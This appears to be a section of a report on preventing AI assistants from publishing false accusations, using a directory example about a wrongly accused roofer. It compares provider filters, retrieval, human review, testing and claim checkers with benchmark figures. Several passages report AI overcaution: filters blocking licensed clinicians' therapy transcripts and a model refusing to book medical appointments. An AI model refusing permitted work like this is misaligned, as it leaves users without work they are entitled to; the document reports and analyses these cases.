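| | Customer cannot turn off | On by default | Off by default | Defamation category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | Protections against severe harms | No adjustable filters, for Gemini 2.5 and later | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit and dangerous content, attempts to bypass filters | No |
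| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | None listed | Hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity; attempts to bypass safeguards; protected text and code | None listed for text | No |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Nothing | Nothing until someone installs it | All 14 categories | Yes |

Google leaves its adjustable filters off, citing the model's "inherent safety", and advises customers to change them only if their application consistently requires it. The protections that stay on cover harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*. Microsoft applies its four main text filters to prompts and answers, and lets customers configure them. It trained and tested these filters in eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others.

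The statement that the roofer was convicted of fraud would almost certainly reach the vendor under either company's default settings, because it is not hateful, violent, sexual or threatening. Stricter settings probably wouldn't change that. Microsoft does have filters concerned with real people, but they check for problems that are evident from the request itself, such as asking an image generator to depict a public figure or asking a model that accepts images to identify someone.

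How far a provider can rely on the model in place of a filter seems to depend on the type of harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) measured how often models declined prompts in Llama Guard's 14 categories, excluding refusals by the surrounding service. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 92% of the violent-crime prompts and 17% of the defamation prompts. These numbers are rough, since other models in the comparison answered only about 200 prompts each, or around 14 per category. Not every answer to a defamation prompt was a failure either, because a model can answer some questions about a person's reputation truthfully. Still, Google's reason for leaving the filters off looks much stronger for violence than for defamation.

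### The view across customers

A provider has an advantage over every vendor because it handles requests from thousands of products. Microsoft and OpenAI already monitor these requests for abuse. In principle, a provider that kept the text could also notice its model making the same accusation against the same person in fifty unrelated products.

The provider could use repetition to decide which claims to investigate first, though repetition alone wouldn't show that the accusation was false, because a model repeats true stories too. The provider might well find a false claim about a public figure this way, but probably not the answer about the roofer, which came from one search on one page and may never have appeared again.

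Providers also lack information about the product's purpose, which can make their filters too strict. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, complained that the self-harm filter was blocking transcripts of therapy sessions. The users were licensed clinicians who had their patients' consent and had to document what patients said. The filter could check only the words, which in another product might have been a reason to intervene. In reply to Rehman (2025), a Microsoft moderator acknowledged that the default filters sometimes block legitimate text and suggested creating a custom filter. These are individual complaints on a support forum, so they don't show how often this happens.

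Customers may not know which layer stopped an answer. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) reports that the service refused requests to book medical appointments even with the violence and self-harm filters at their least strict blocking level. Microsoft's filters normally return an error code or a notice that names the category. A polite apology is more likely to have come from the model, in which case changing the filter settings would not have fixed the problem.

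A defamation category could still help the directory if the provider used it to label answers instead of blocking them. In the example above, a filter that reliably detected accusations would label 40 answers in 1,000, and the vendor could run a slower claim check on those alone. The threshold for labelling should be low, because a needless check does much less harm than a missed accusation. Microsoft already labels some text that its filters let through, but only for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. When the Gemini API blocks an answer, it returns an error without the text, so the vendor has nothing to check. For now, a vendor that wants accusations labelled on either service has to run its own filter.

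## Checks that only the integrator can make

The vendor can run its own filter, and it also decides which questions the assistant answers, which documents the model reads and what happens to an answer before a homeowner sees it. It can also use information that the developer and the cloud host don't have. The vendor and the directory know that people use the assistant to choose a tradesman, that most are about to spend money, and that many will ask whether a firm is honest. The directory also holds each firm's address, company number and owner's name, and perhaps a copy of its insurance certificate.

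However, a business knows far more about itself than about other people. A bank can check anything its assistant says about the bank's own fees. The directory's assistant describes thousands of other firms, and the directory has no special knowledge of whether a roofer has a criminal record. The vendor also owns the software but not the facts, so it can't compare addresses unless the directory supplies them.

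### Instructions and limits on subject

Standing instructions are the easiest control to add. The vendor could tell the model to mention a conviction only if the source gives the same business address as the listing. This instruction targets the mistake about the roofer, but the model may not follow it, even when the request includes the listing's address.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes a case in which Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute and told it to use Radio France's material where possible. The answer quoted a Radio France programme but linked to a video from the British newspaper the Telegraph that contained none of the quoted material. That request was in the user's message. A model might give more weight to a vendor's standing instructions, but it isn't guaranteed to follow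 either. Instructions can also do harm. If the directory asks for a confident tone, the model is less likely to say that it can't tell two firms apart.

The vendor could instead limit the subjects the assistant covers, so that it discusses services, prices and reviews but declines questions about an owner's past. Google says it similarly suppresses AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, for sensitive or dangerous topics. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of them, and markedly less often for politically sensitive topics. Google seems to allow overviews on health. When Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, overviews appeared for 96.4% of them.

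Limits on subject don't reliably separate harmful output from harmless output. If a customer's review reads, "He took my deposit and vanished," a summary of reviews can repeat the accusation even though it is on a permitted subject. The vendor could exclude reviews too, but then homeowners would have little reason to use the assistant.

### Retrieval from vetted documents

*Retrieval* means finding documents and giving them to the model along with the question. The directory's assistant searches the open web, but the vendor could restrict it to approved documents, such as the directory's own listings, insurance certificates and a trade body's register. The report about the other roofer would then never reach the model.

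Companies that sell legal research tools have made large claims for this method, such as LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three such tools with 202 legal questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that they couldn't pick questions to suit a result. Legal experts scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as false or misleading if it contained a factual error or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked sources.

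| | Accurate | Incomplete | False or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4, working without any documents, gave false or misleading answers to 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore seems to help, and Westlaw's tool is a useful comparison because it appears to run on GPT-4. But the gap may overstate the benefit, because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably led it to guess.

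Ask Practical Law AI comes closest to a directory that uses only vetted documents, because it draws solely on articles by the company's own lawyers. It left most questions without a complete answer, and almost half of its complete answers were false or misleading. In one of these, it said that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, the area covered by one federal appeals court. The article it cited correctly reported that this court had held such a ban unconstitutional.

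The causes of error differed between products. Poor search contributed to 47% of the false or misleading answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Faulty reasoning contributed to 28% and 61% respectively (an answer could have several causes). A better search engine would therefore probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often found relevant documents but misread them.

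Some of the mistakes resemble the roofer's case. Asked about notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI named a real case that he could not have decided. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the search picked it partly because the plaintiff was named William Luther. In another answer, Westlaw's tool said a court held a position that the cited passage attributed to the defendant. A model that reads about a roofer's trial could similarly report the prosecutor's allegation as a verdict.

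These tests date from spring 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products have changed. The error rates are probably out of date, but the types of error can still help a vendor decide what to test.

### Answers with sources that are still wrong

*Groundedness* means that the documents given to a model support its claim, whether or not those documents are right. *Factuality* means that the claim is true. An answer can have one without the other. Gemini's answer about the salute relied on a satirical radio segment, so even an accurate quotation with a working link would have been poor evidence.

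This example comes from a study in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had problems with factual accuracy. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the others. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes questions added by individual broadcasters.

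The raters worked for broadcasters, which compete with these assistants for readers and want regulators to act, so they may have been strict. But in a comparison limited to the BBC's own tests, the share of answers they found to have significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds. No later round seems to exist, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026.

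Newer evidence comes from Google's AI Overviews. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that OpenAI used to compare abstention. In February 2026, 91% of the overviews it could assess gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Three studies have now measured how often the cited sources support what an overview says:

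| | Searches | Supported by the cited sources |
|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Short factual questions, February 2026 | 67% of claims |
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Trending US searches, March and April 2026 | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | 57% of statements with a citation |

The differences don't show a trend, because the questions and methods varied. Oumi compared claims only with the passages Google had linked, so a fact from elsewhere on the same page would count as unsupported. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used the full pages. They found that the sources contradicted 4.1% of claims and that the text they could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. The health figure leaves out statements without a citation, including factual claims that made up 20.8% of all statements.

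Oumi has a commercial interest in the result, since it builds the kind of checker it used. Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes" and objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi checked its automatic judges by hand, but only on a small sample. Agnoli and colleagues used a public version of Oumi's checker and tested it on 100 statements. Its verdicts matched those of human coders on 81, and it was too strict in 16 of the other 19. The 57% figure is corrected for such errors.

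Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against physician-written criteria, and found that an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of overviews contained it. Similarly, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that source quality was largely independent of how faithfully the overview reported the sources. A vendor that replaces poor websites with good ones therefore solves only part of the problem.

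Links were also missing more often when users most needed them. In the health study, 17.6% of overviews on high-risk questions cited no source, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

Web search can make a capable model's answers worse if it supplies bad material. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. These products differ in several ways, so the result can't isolate the effect of search, but it does suggest that a vendor should test its finished product rather than rely on the model's reputation.

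### Keyword filters and fixed answers

The vendor's software can search answers from the host for words such as "convicted", "fraud" and "prison". A German clinic stopped its chatbot's false answers with an instruction and such a filter. Keywords work well when a business already knows which false statement to look for, but the directory can't predict the next one. A filter for "fraud" would miss "he conned pensioners" and flag "pays through a service with fraud protection". It also checks only the wording, so it can't separate true accusations from false ones any better than the provider's category filter can.

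What the software does after a match also matters. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues think the software may have suppressed citations to cases marked as bad law while leaving the rule in the text. That would make the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check. The directory would make the same mistake if it removed links to crime reports but kept the sentences based on them. It would be safer to hold back the whole answer, or at least the whole accusation.

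For sensitive questions, the vendor can bypass the model and return a *fixed answer*, which the directory has written in advance. When a homeowner asks whether a firm is trustworthy, the reply could give its average rating, the date the directory last checked its insurance, and directions for looking up court judgments. Nothing in that text can accuse the roofer of fraud. But the software has to recognise the question. It can easily recognise "Is this firm trustworthy?", but it might pass "Would you let him into your mother's house?" to the model. The fixed answer also leaves out real convictions, including those of the 30 guilty owners in the earlier example, which the homeowner would have to find in the court records.

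### Human review

In that example, 40 of every 1,000 answers contained an accusation, and 10 of the 40 were false. Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to compare each accusation with the listing and the original report. Checking all 40 would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. A directory with 1,000 answers a day would therefore need roughly one full-time reviewer, and a directory with 50,000 would need more than forty. These estimates also assume that the software finds every accusation and sends the reviewer nothing else.

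While the employee checks, the assistant could show the firm's reviews and hold back only the accusation, which would protect the roofer and still give the homeowner something useful.

Reviewers can only check output well if they have access to the evidence. An accusation with a link to a real newspaper looks convincing, and the employee has to open the report and notice the address. Even trained people miss such things. In April 2026, according to LLRX, a US federal appeals court found errors in a legal brief prepared with CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, even though lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file and usually have longer than ten minutes to do it. Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. When a fourth rater rescored 48 of the legal tools' answers, the overall verdict matched the original in 85.4% of cases.

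### Tests before launch

The vendor can find some faults before any homeowner does by asking the questions it expects homeowners to ask. The legal study is a useful model because it included questions with false premises and questions whose answers depended on time and place, as well as ordinary ones. For the directory, a tester could ask about pairs of firms with similar names and firms that have changed owners, and could include leading questions such as "What was the owner convicted of?" about someone with no convictions. The directory could also ask some firms to check the answers about themselves.

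Random questions are also necessary, because difficult ones can't show how often the assistant fails in normal use. If a share p of answers contains a false accusation, the chance that n random test questions reveal none is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| True rate of false accusations | 100 questions | 300 questions | 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 5% |

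A vendor that asks 100 questions and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned very little. If 1 in 100 answers is actually wrong, as in the directory example, the vendor would still get a clean result more than a third of the time.

A good result may not last, either. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff compared the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many were reliable, but some gave outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent. Several chatbots also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A directory that covers both England and Scotland should test for that mistake if its assistant answers questions about building rules.

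### What a small vendor can manage

Most of these controls cost money, and many vendors have little of it. The products in the legal study came from companies with large databases and, in Practical Law's case, more than 650 lawyers working as editors. Google controls the model, the search engine and the finished page behind its AI Overviews. If these companies still had such high error rates, a ten-person software firm is unlikely to do better on equally broad questions, but it can choose narrower ones. An assistant that reports only opening hours and insurance status needs far less checking than one that answers questions about anything on the web.

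Small vendors also can't look inside the model, and it can change without their knowledge. Magesh and colleagues noticed the legal tools' answers changing during their study but couldn't tell whether the model's developer or the legal company was responsible. An update can also improve some results and worsen others. The Decoder reports that when Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of correct overviews in Oumi's tests rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct ones that readers couldn't verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%. A vendor that tested only for correct answers would have missed the drop in verifiability.

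The directory may be in an even weaker position than its vendor, because it sees only the finished product. LexisNexis prohibited automated queries in its terms of service, so the researchers had to paste each question in by hand. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, refused them access to one tool three times and granted it only after they published their first results. A directory whose vendor set similar terms could not easily run 3,000 test questions.

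*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), an account of an industry meeting on software supply chains, reports that organisations find it hard to choose third-party models they can trust, and that teams often rely on company agreements and internal checks. A vendor can't learn from an agreement how often the model confuses two people with the same name, though the agreement may settle who pays for the error.

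There is little evidence about who developers think should handle safety. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) draws on interviews with people who build software on AI models. One thought the most important safety concern arises when a team connects a model to a system with outside users, and they listed hallucination among the critical risks. That developer evidently didn't assume the model's supplier had solved the problem, but a single interview can't show how common this view is.

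Model developers expect help from the companies that use their models. In its report on the open model *Gemma 2* (2024), Google wrote that responsibility for model safety "also relies on downstream developers", and it offered tools to support them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes safety tests for finished applications, warns that such tests may shift the burden of evaluation away from the leading model developers. It recommends them only as an addition to the developers' own tests. This seems right for the directory's assistant, since the vendor can test the model but can't retrain it if it guesses too readily.

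Even a very small vendor can make some useful checks. Its software could extract the business address from each web page and discard any accusation whose source gives a different address from the listing. This would have stopped the false statement about the roofer if the news report included an address. But many court reports give only a name, an age and a town, and comparing these with the listing requires a program that can interpret the report.

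## How a claim checker works and how often it is right

A claim checker makes this comparison for every statement in an answer. Checking is necessary even when a capable model has been given the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public test from October 2026 in which the latest models from four leading developers hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2% when summarising a supplied text.

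### One paragraph, claim by claim

Suppose the directory's assistant wrote: "This firm has good reviews and has traded since 2008. Its owner was convicted of fraud in 2019. He gives a ten-year guarantee on new roofs."

The checker first splits the paragraph into single claims, usually with a language model. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a checker that runs on a consumer graphics card. HallDetect has the model copy each claim word for word, because a model that paraphrases may silently correct the mistake the checker is supposed to find.

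A claim such as "Its owner was convicted of fraud in 2019" can't be checked alone, so the software next adds whatever the claim needs to stand by itself. If the listing's address is 4 Mill Road, the four claims become:

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The roofing firm at 4 Mill Road has good reviews | The directory's reviews | Supported |
| The roofing firm at 4 Mill Road has traded since 2008 | The firm's website | Supported |
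| The owner of the roofing firm at 4 Mill Road was convicted of fraud in 2019 | A news report about a firm at another address | Not supported |
| The owner of the roofing firm at 4 Mill Road gives a ten-year guarantee on new roofs | The firm's website | Supported |

Tests suggest that the rewriting hardly matters. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checker of the same name, had GPT-4 rewrite claims from seven datasets so that they stood alone. GPT-4 was no more accurate at checking the rewritten claims, and most of the smaller checkers did slightly worse. The paper suggests that when a search has already found documents on the right subject, a checker can guess what "he" or "the firm" means. In the directory example, the four pages concern two different firms, so a checker could easily guess wrong.

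The checker then needs evidence, which it can take from the pages the assistant read or from a new search. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, built a checker that fetches five search results at a time and decides whether they are enough to judge the claim. If they aren't, it rewrites the query and tries again, up to five times. It opens the most promising pages and keeps the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. An older checker called SAFE reads only search engine snippets. On about 120 claims from answers to research questions, the new checker agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported the content, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Snippets are particularly risky for the roofer because they might show the name and the verdict but cut off the town.

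To judge the claim, HallDetect uses a small model trained to estimate the probability that a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. It divides the source into passages of five different lengths, at most 31 in all, and calculates

score = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

The two probabilities can come from different passages. Suppose the news report supports the vague claim "Its owner was convicted of fraud in 2019" with a probability of 0.95, and no passage contradicts it with a probability above 0.02. The score is 0.93, and the claim passes. If the claim also gave the address, the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.10, for a score of −0.05. A score near zero means that the evidence doesn't settle whether the claim is true. HallDetect flags the whole answer if any claim scores zero or less.

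*MiniCheck*, another checker, instead counts a sentence as supported if any document supports it. That is sensible when all the documents are about the right firm, but here the one report about the wrong roofer could be enough for the checker to approve the accusation.

Finally, the software has to act on the verdicts by blocking the answer, rewriting it without the unsupported claim, or showing the claim with a warning label. Rewriting suits this example because the homeowner still learns about the reviews and the guarantee. The software should check the new version too, since removing a sentence can change what "he" refers to in the next one. A label such as "unverified" is reasonable for a doubtful founding date but a poor choice for the fraud claim, because the homeowner would still read the accusation and might hire someone else.

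*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a checker that reports whether the supplied text contradicts a claim or just doesn't support it. For ordinary facts, the vendor could delete contradicted claims and label unsupported ones. The vendor should probably delete an accusation of crime in either case.

### A score for the whole answer

Researchers often summarise a checker's verdicts as *factual precision*:

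factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

The roofer's paragraph scores 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. *FActScore* (2023) popularised this measure and averages it over all the questions a model answers. The measure ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model can score higher by making fewer claims.

Factual precision is useful for comparing models but not for deciding whether to release an answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that the measure assumes every fact matters equally, so a wrong founding date lowers the score as much as a false claim that someone was convicted. The score also depends on how finely the software splits the text. If it treated the conviction and its date as two claims, the same paragraph would score 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

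### Supported by what?

All these verdicts are about groundedness, which Oukelmoun and colleagues call "faithfulness", not factuality. If the newspaper had confused the two roofers and printed the wrong address, the checker would approve the fraud claim as supported. It would also reject a true statement about the roofer's insurance if none of the pages mentioned insurance.

A checker can get closer to judging whether a claim is true by looking for evidence beyond the assistant's own sources, but the result depends on what it finds. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which researchers gave models summaries of articles from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The best set-up reached an F1 score of 0.90, averaged over the possible verdicts, far higher than models scored without the summaries.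 But professional fact-checkers had already done the hard part of checking the claims. No fact-checker has written about the roofer, so the nearest equivalent is whatever records the directory has on him.

### Checks that need no documents

Another kind of check is to put the same question to the model several times. The answers tend to match if the model has learned the fact and to vary if it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

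*Semantic entropy* turns this variation into a number. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) credits the method to Farquhar and colleagues (2024). As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps, the software collects K answers and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that different wordings of one answer count once. It then calculates

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. Suppose the vendor asks ten times whether the owner has a criminal record, and six answers say no, three say fraud and one says theft. With natural logarithms, H is 0.90. If all ten agreed, H would be 0, and for Kalai's three birthdays it is 1.10.

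A long answer contains many claims, and perhaps only one of them is a guess. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to single claims by collecting 25 new answers and sorting them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The vendor could then score the claim about the conviction separately from the claims about the reviews.

These methods measure consistency, so they can detect guesses but not mistakes the model makes every time. The assistant's false statement came from a web page. If the software supplied the same four pages for each attempt, the model could easily report the conviction all ten times, and an entropy of 0 would make the claim look safe. Comparing repeated answers is more useful when the model relies on memory, as it did for the birthdays.

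### What the benchmarks measured

The standard test of groundedness is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced in 2024. It combined ten existing datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that the maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth. The score is *balanced accuracy*:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of unsupported claims caught + share of supported claims passed)

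In this report's terms, that is the average of recall and one minus the false-positive rate. A checker that approved everything would score 50%.

In 2024, GPT-4 averaged 75.3% on the leaderboard's original ten datasets. MiniCheck's best version, a far smaller model, scored 74.7% and checked the 13,000 test claims for $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. By November 2026, the highest published average on the leaderboard was about 79.5%, by nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell a checker called GauntletScore, measured 79.5% for it on 29,320 claims. Without RAGTruth, a dataset the 2024 scores did not include, both newer checkers average between 78% and 79%, only three or four points above GPT-4's 2024 score.

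All the leading checkers score about 60% on ExpertQA, one of the eleven datasets, and errors in its labels may be part of the reason. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had people re-examine cases where their own checker disagreed with the labels of ExpertQA and two other older benchmarks. Many of the labels turned out to be wrong or debatable. On one of the other two benchmarks, the checker's estimated accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high, because re-examining only the disagreements can raise a checker's score but can't lower it.

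A single score also hides which mistakes a checker makes. The table gives the two kinds of error separately for four checkers:

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught (recall) | Supported claims wrongly flagged (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 77% | 18% |
| One of the cheap models inside GauntletScore, used alone | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 27% |
| Jev | 77% | 18% |

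The first two rows are averages over all eleven datasets. The other two come from *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev on the same 495 claims, so they are not directly comparable with the first two. Jev is a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. Averaged over the datasets, the two models' balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.3% for Jev. But Jev approved 23% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra only 14%, and that difference matters more to the roofer than their similar accuracy.

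A second checker adds less protection than it seems to, because some claims are hard for any checker. GPT-6 Astra and Jev both approved 24 of the 198 unsupported claims, or 12%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have approved the same unsupported claim about 3% of the time.

GauntletScore questions models from three companies and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. Used alone, the strictest of the three models caught slightly more unsupported claims than GauntletScore did, but it also flagged more supported ones.

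RAGTruth (2024) is probably the dataset closest to what the directory's assistant does. It contains answers that models wrote from supplied documents, and human annotators marked the words that the documents didn't support. GauntletScore caught 91% of RAGTruth's unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 15% of the supported ones. Only about 8% of the claims were unsupported, so roughly two out of three flags were wrong.

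News summaries with a single wrong detail are harder to check. In one of the datasets, only 57 of 558 summaries were unsupported, and GauntletScore caught 33 of them, which was enough for the best result on the leaderboard. The cheap model in the table caught 21. The errors that only GauntletScore caught included swapped sides and wrong times or quantities. The roofer's paragraph also has one false sentence among true ones, which is a good reason to check sentences separately.

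Newer checkers also do better on tests that earlier ones did poorly on. *FaithBench* (2024) collected summaries on which existing checkers often disagreed, and found those checkers only about 50% accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported 84% balanced accuracy on FaithBench for a checker that used OpenAI's o3-mini.

The most demanding of these recent tests uses claims from long research reports and requires the checker to find its own evidence. Huang and colleagues found that four older checkers that search the web, including SAFE, were right 53% to 59% of the time. They often labeled a claim unsupported because their search had failed. The researchers' own agent, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, reached 83% with GPT-4.1 and 87% with GPT-5. Experts set some of the benchmark's labels by reviewing this agent's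 earlier verdicts, which may have raised its score.

Specialists with PhD-level training did surprisingly badly when they judged claims in their own fields without help. Some claims contained errors that the researchers had planted. The specialists were right on 60.8% of the claims with a known answer, and their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed verdicts and evidence from a series of improving agents. A directory that uses human reviewers should therefore show them the checker's evidence along with its verdict.

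### When false accusations are rare

Benchmarks contain far more errors than ordinary traffic does. Suppose the vendor's products make 1,000,000 claims, of which 1,000 are both false and damaging. A checker with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate catches 800 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,000 claims, which is 49,950. In general, for recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

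precision = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

which here comes to about 1.6%.

The vendor can improve this greatly by checking fewer claims. Suppose a first stage, like the accusation filter suggested earlier, picks out 20,000 claims that accuse someone of something, and these include 950 of the 1,000 false and damaging ones. The same checker then gives these results:

| | Claims checked | False and damaging among them | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
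|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every claim | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| Check accusing claims only | 20,000 | 950 | 760 | about 950 | 44% |

The first stage reduces catches by 40 but cuts false alarms by 98%. At ten minutes per flag, as assumed earlier, a person would need about 285 hours to review all the flags, instead of nearly 8,500.

Real checkers would probably do worse than this. A recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% give a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, well above the best average on LLM-AggreFact. With GauntletScore's average rates, the two-stage arrangement would catch 733 false accusations and wrongly flag about 3,450 other claims, a precision of 18%. With GPT-6 Astra's rates, it would catch 816 false accusations, but its precision would fall to 14%. These estimates also assume that accusations are no harder to check than other claims, which is doubtful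 when two people share a name.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found the same effect in programs that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are fake, as the paper assumes, only one in every six to ten flags from even the best independent programs is correct. A model that could search several databases caught more of the fake references, but it also flagged over 40% of genuine ones, because it tended to treat one missing record as proof of invention.

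The best arrangement here also had two stages. A rule-based program settled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. Together they caught 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine references, a precision of about 35%. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit because they developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark.

A conviction may be real even if a claim checker can't find a court report of it. The vendor still has good reason to withhold an accusation it can't support, because publishing a false accusation does more harm than leaving out some true ones. But applying the same rule to every kind of claim would remove a lot of accurate information about small firms that hardly appear on the web.

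### Cost and delay

Splitting text into claims multiplies the number of checks. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers warned in 2024 that verifying an answer with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it.

Splitting doesn't always improve accuracy enough to justify the expense. When *MiniCheck* broke its test sentences into smaller facts, GPT-4's score rose by only 0.3 points and the small checker's fell by 1.4, while the expense grew two to four times. A vendor could reasonably check whole sentences and split only those that contain an accusation.

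Prices now vary enormously between checkers:

| | 1,000,000 claims | 20,000 accusing claims |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, evidence supplied | $48 | $1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, evidence supplied | $8,930 | $179 |
| Huang and colleagues' agent, which finds its own evidence | $1,160,000 | $23,200 |

With GPT-4.1, the agent cost $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut this to $0.21 but lowered accuracy from 83% to 76%.

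Another way to save money is to use a cheap checker and send only its uncertain cases to an expensive one. Do Rosario and Atef tested this with Jev and GPT-6 Astra. The combination cost about a third as much as GPT-6 Astra alone and was about as accurate, but it approved 19% of the unsupported claims, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 14%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen claims to GPT-6 Astra gave about the same accuracy, so Jev's confidence was a weak guide to which claims needed a second check. For the directory, the subject of a claim is probably a better guide. Using GPT-6 Astra to check every accusation a second time would cost less than one cent per accusation.

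Delay is harder to avoid because the homeowner is waiting. Methods that need repeated answers typically take several seconds. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) presents a check that takes under a thousandth of a second, but it scores about 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the slower methods score about 0.75. At 0.58, it could at most help decide what to check first. The vendor can also skip unnecessary checks. In *vLLM Semantic Router*, a first stage classifies 40% to 60% of requests, such as those for creative writing, as not needing a factual check. A business directory would probably skip fewer, since nearly all its questions are about facts.

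Many assistants display their answers word by word as the model produces them, so a reader may see a false claim before any check has finished. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how quickly detectors could react on the RAGTruth dataset when set to allow an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens of accurate text. The detectors caught fewer than a third of the false passages as they began, and the better ones needed 11 to 13 tokens to raise the alarm. False passages lasted about 11 tokens on average, so a reader would usually have read the whole passage by then. The setting was also too sensitive for practical use, because answers averaged about 120 tokens and each accurate answer would therefore trigger roughly one false alarm.

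The vendor can avoid the problem by holding each sentence until its check ends. Most sentences in the roofer's paragraph could appear almost immediately, once the first stage found no accusation in them, and only the one about fraud would have to wait. Checks on different claims can also run at the same time, so checking a long answer need not take much longer than checking its slowest claim.

### Who can run each step

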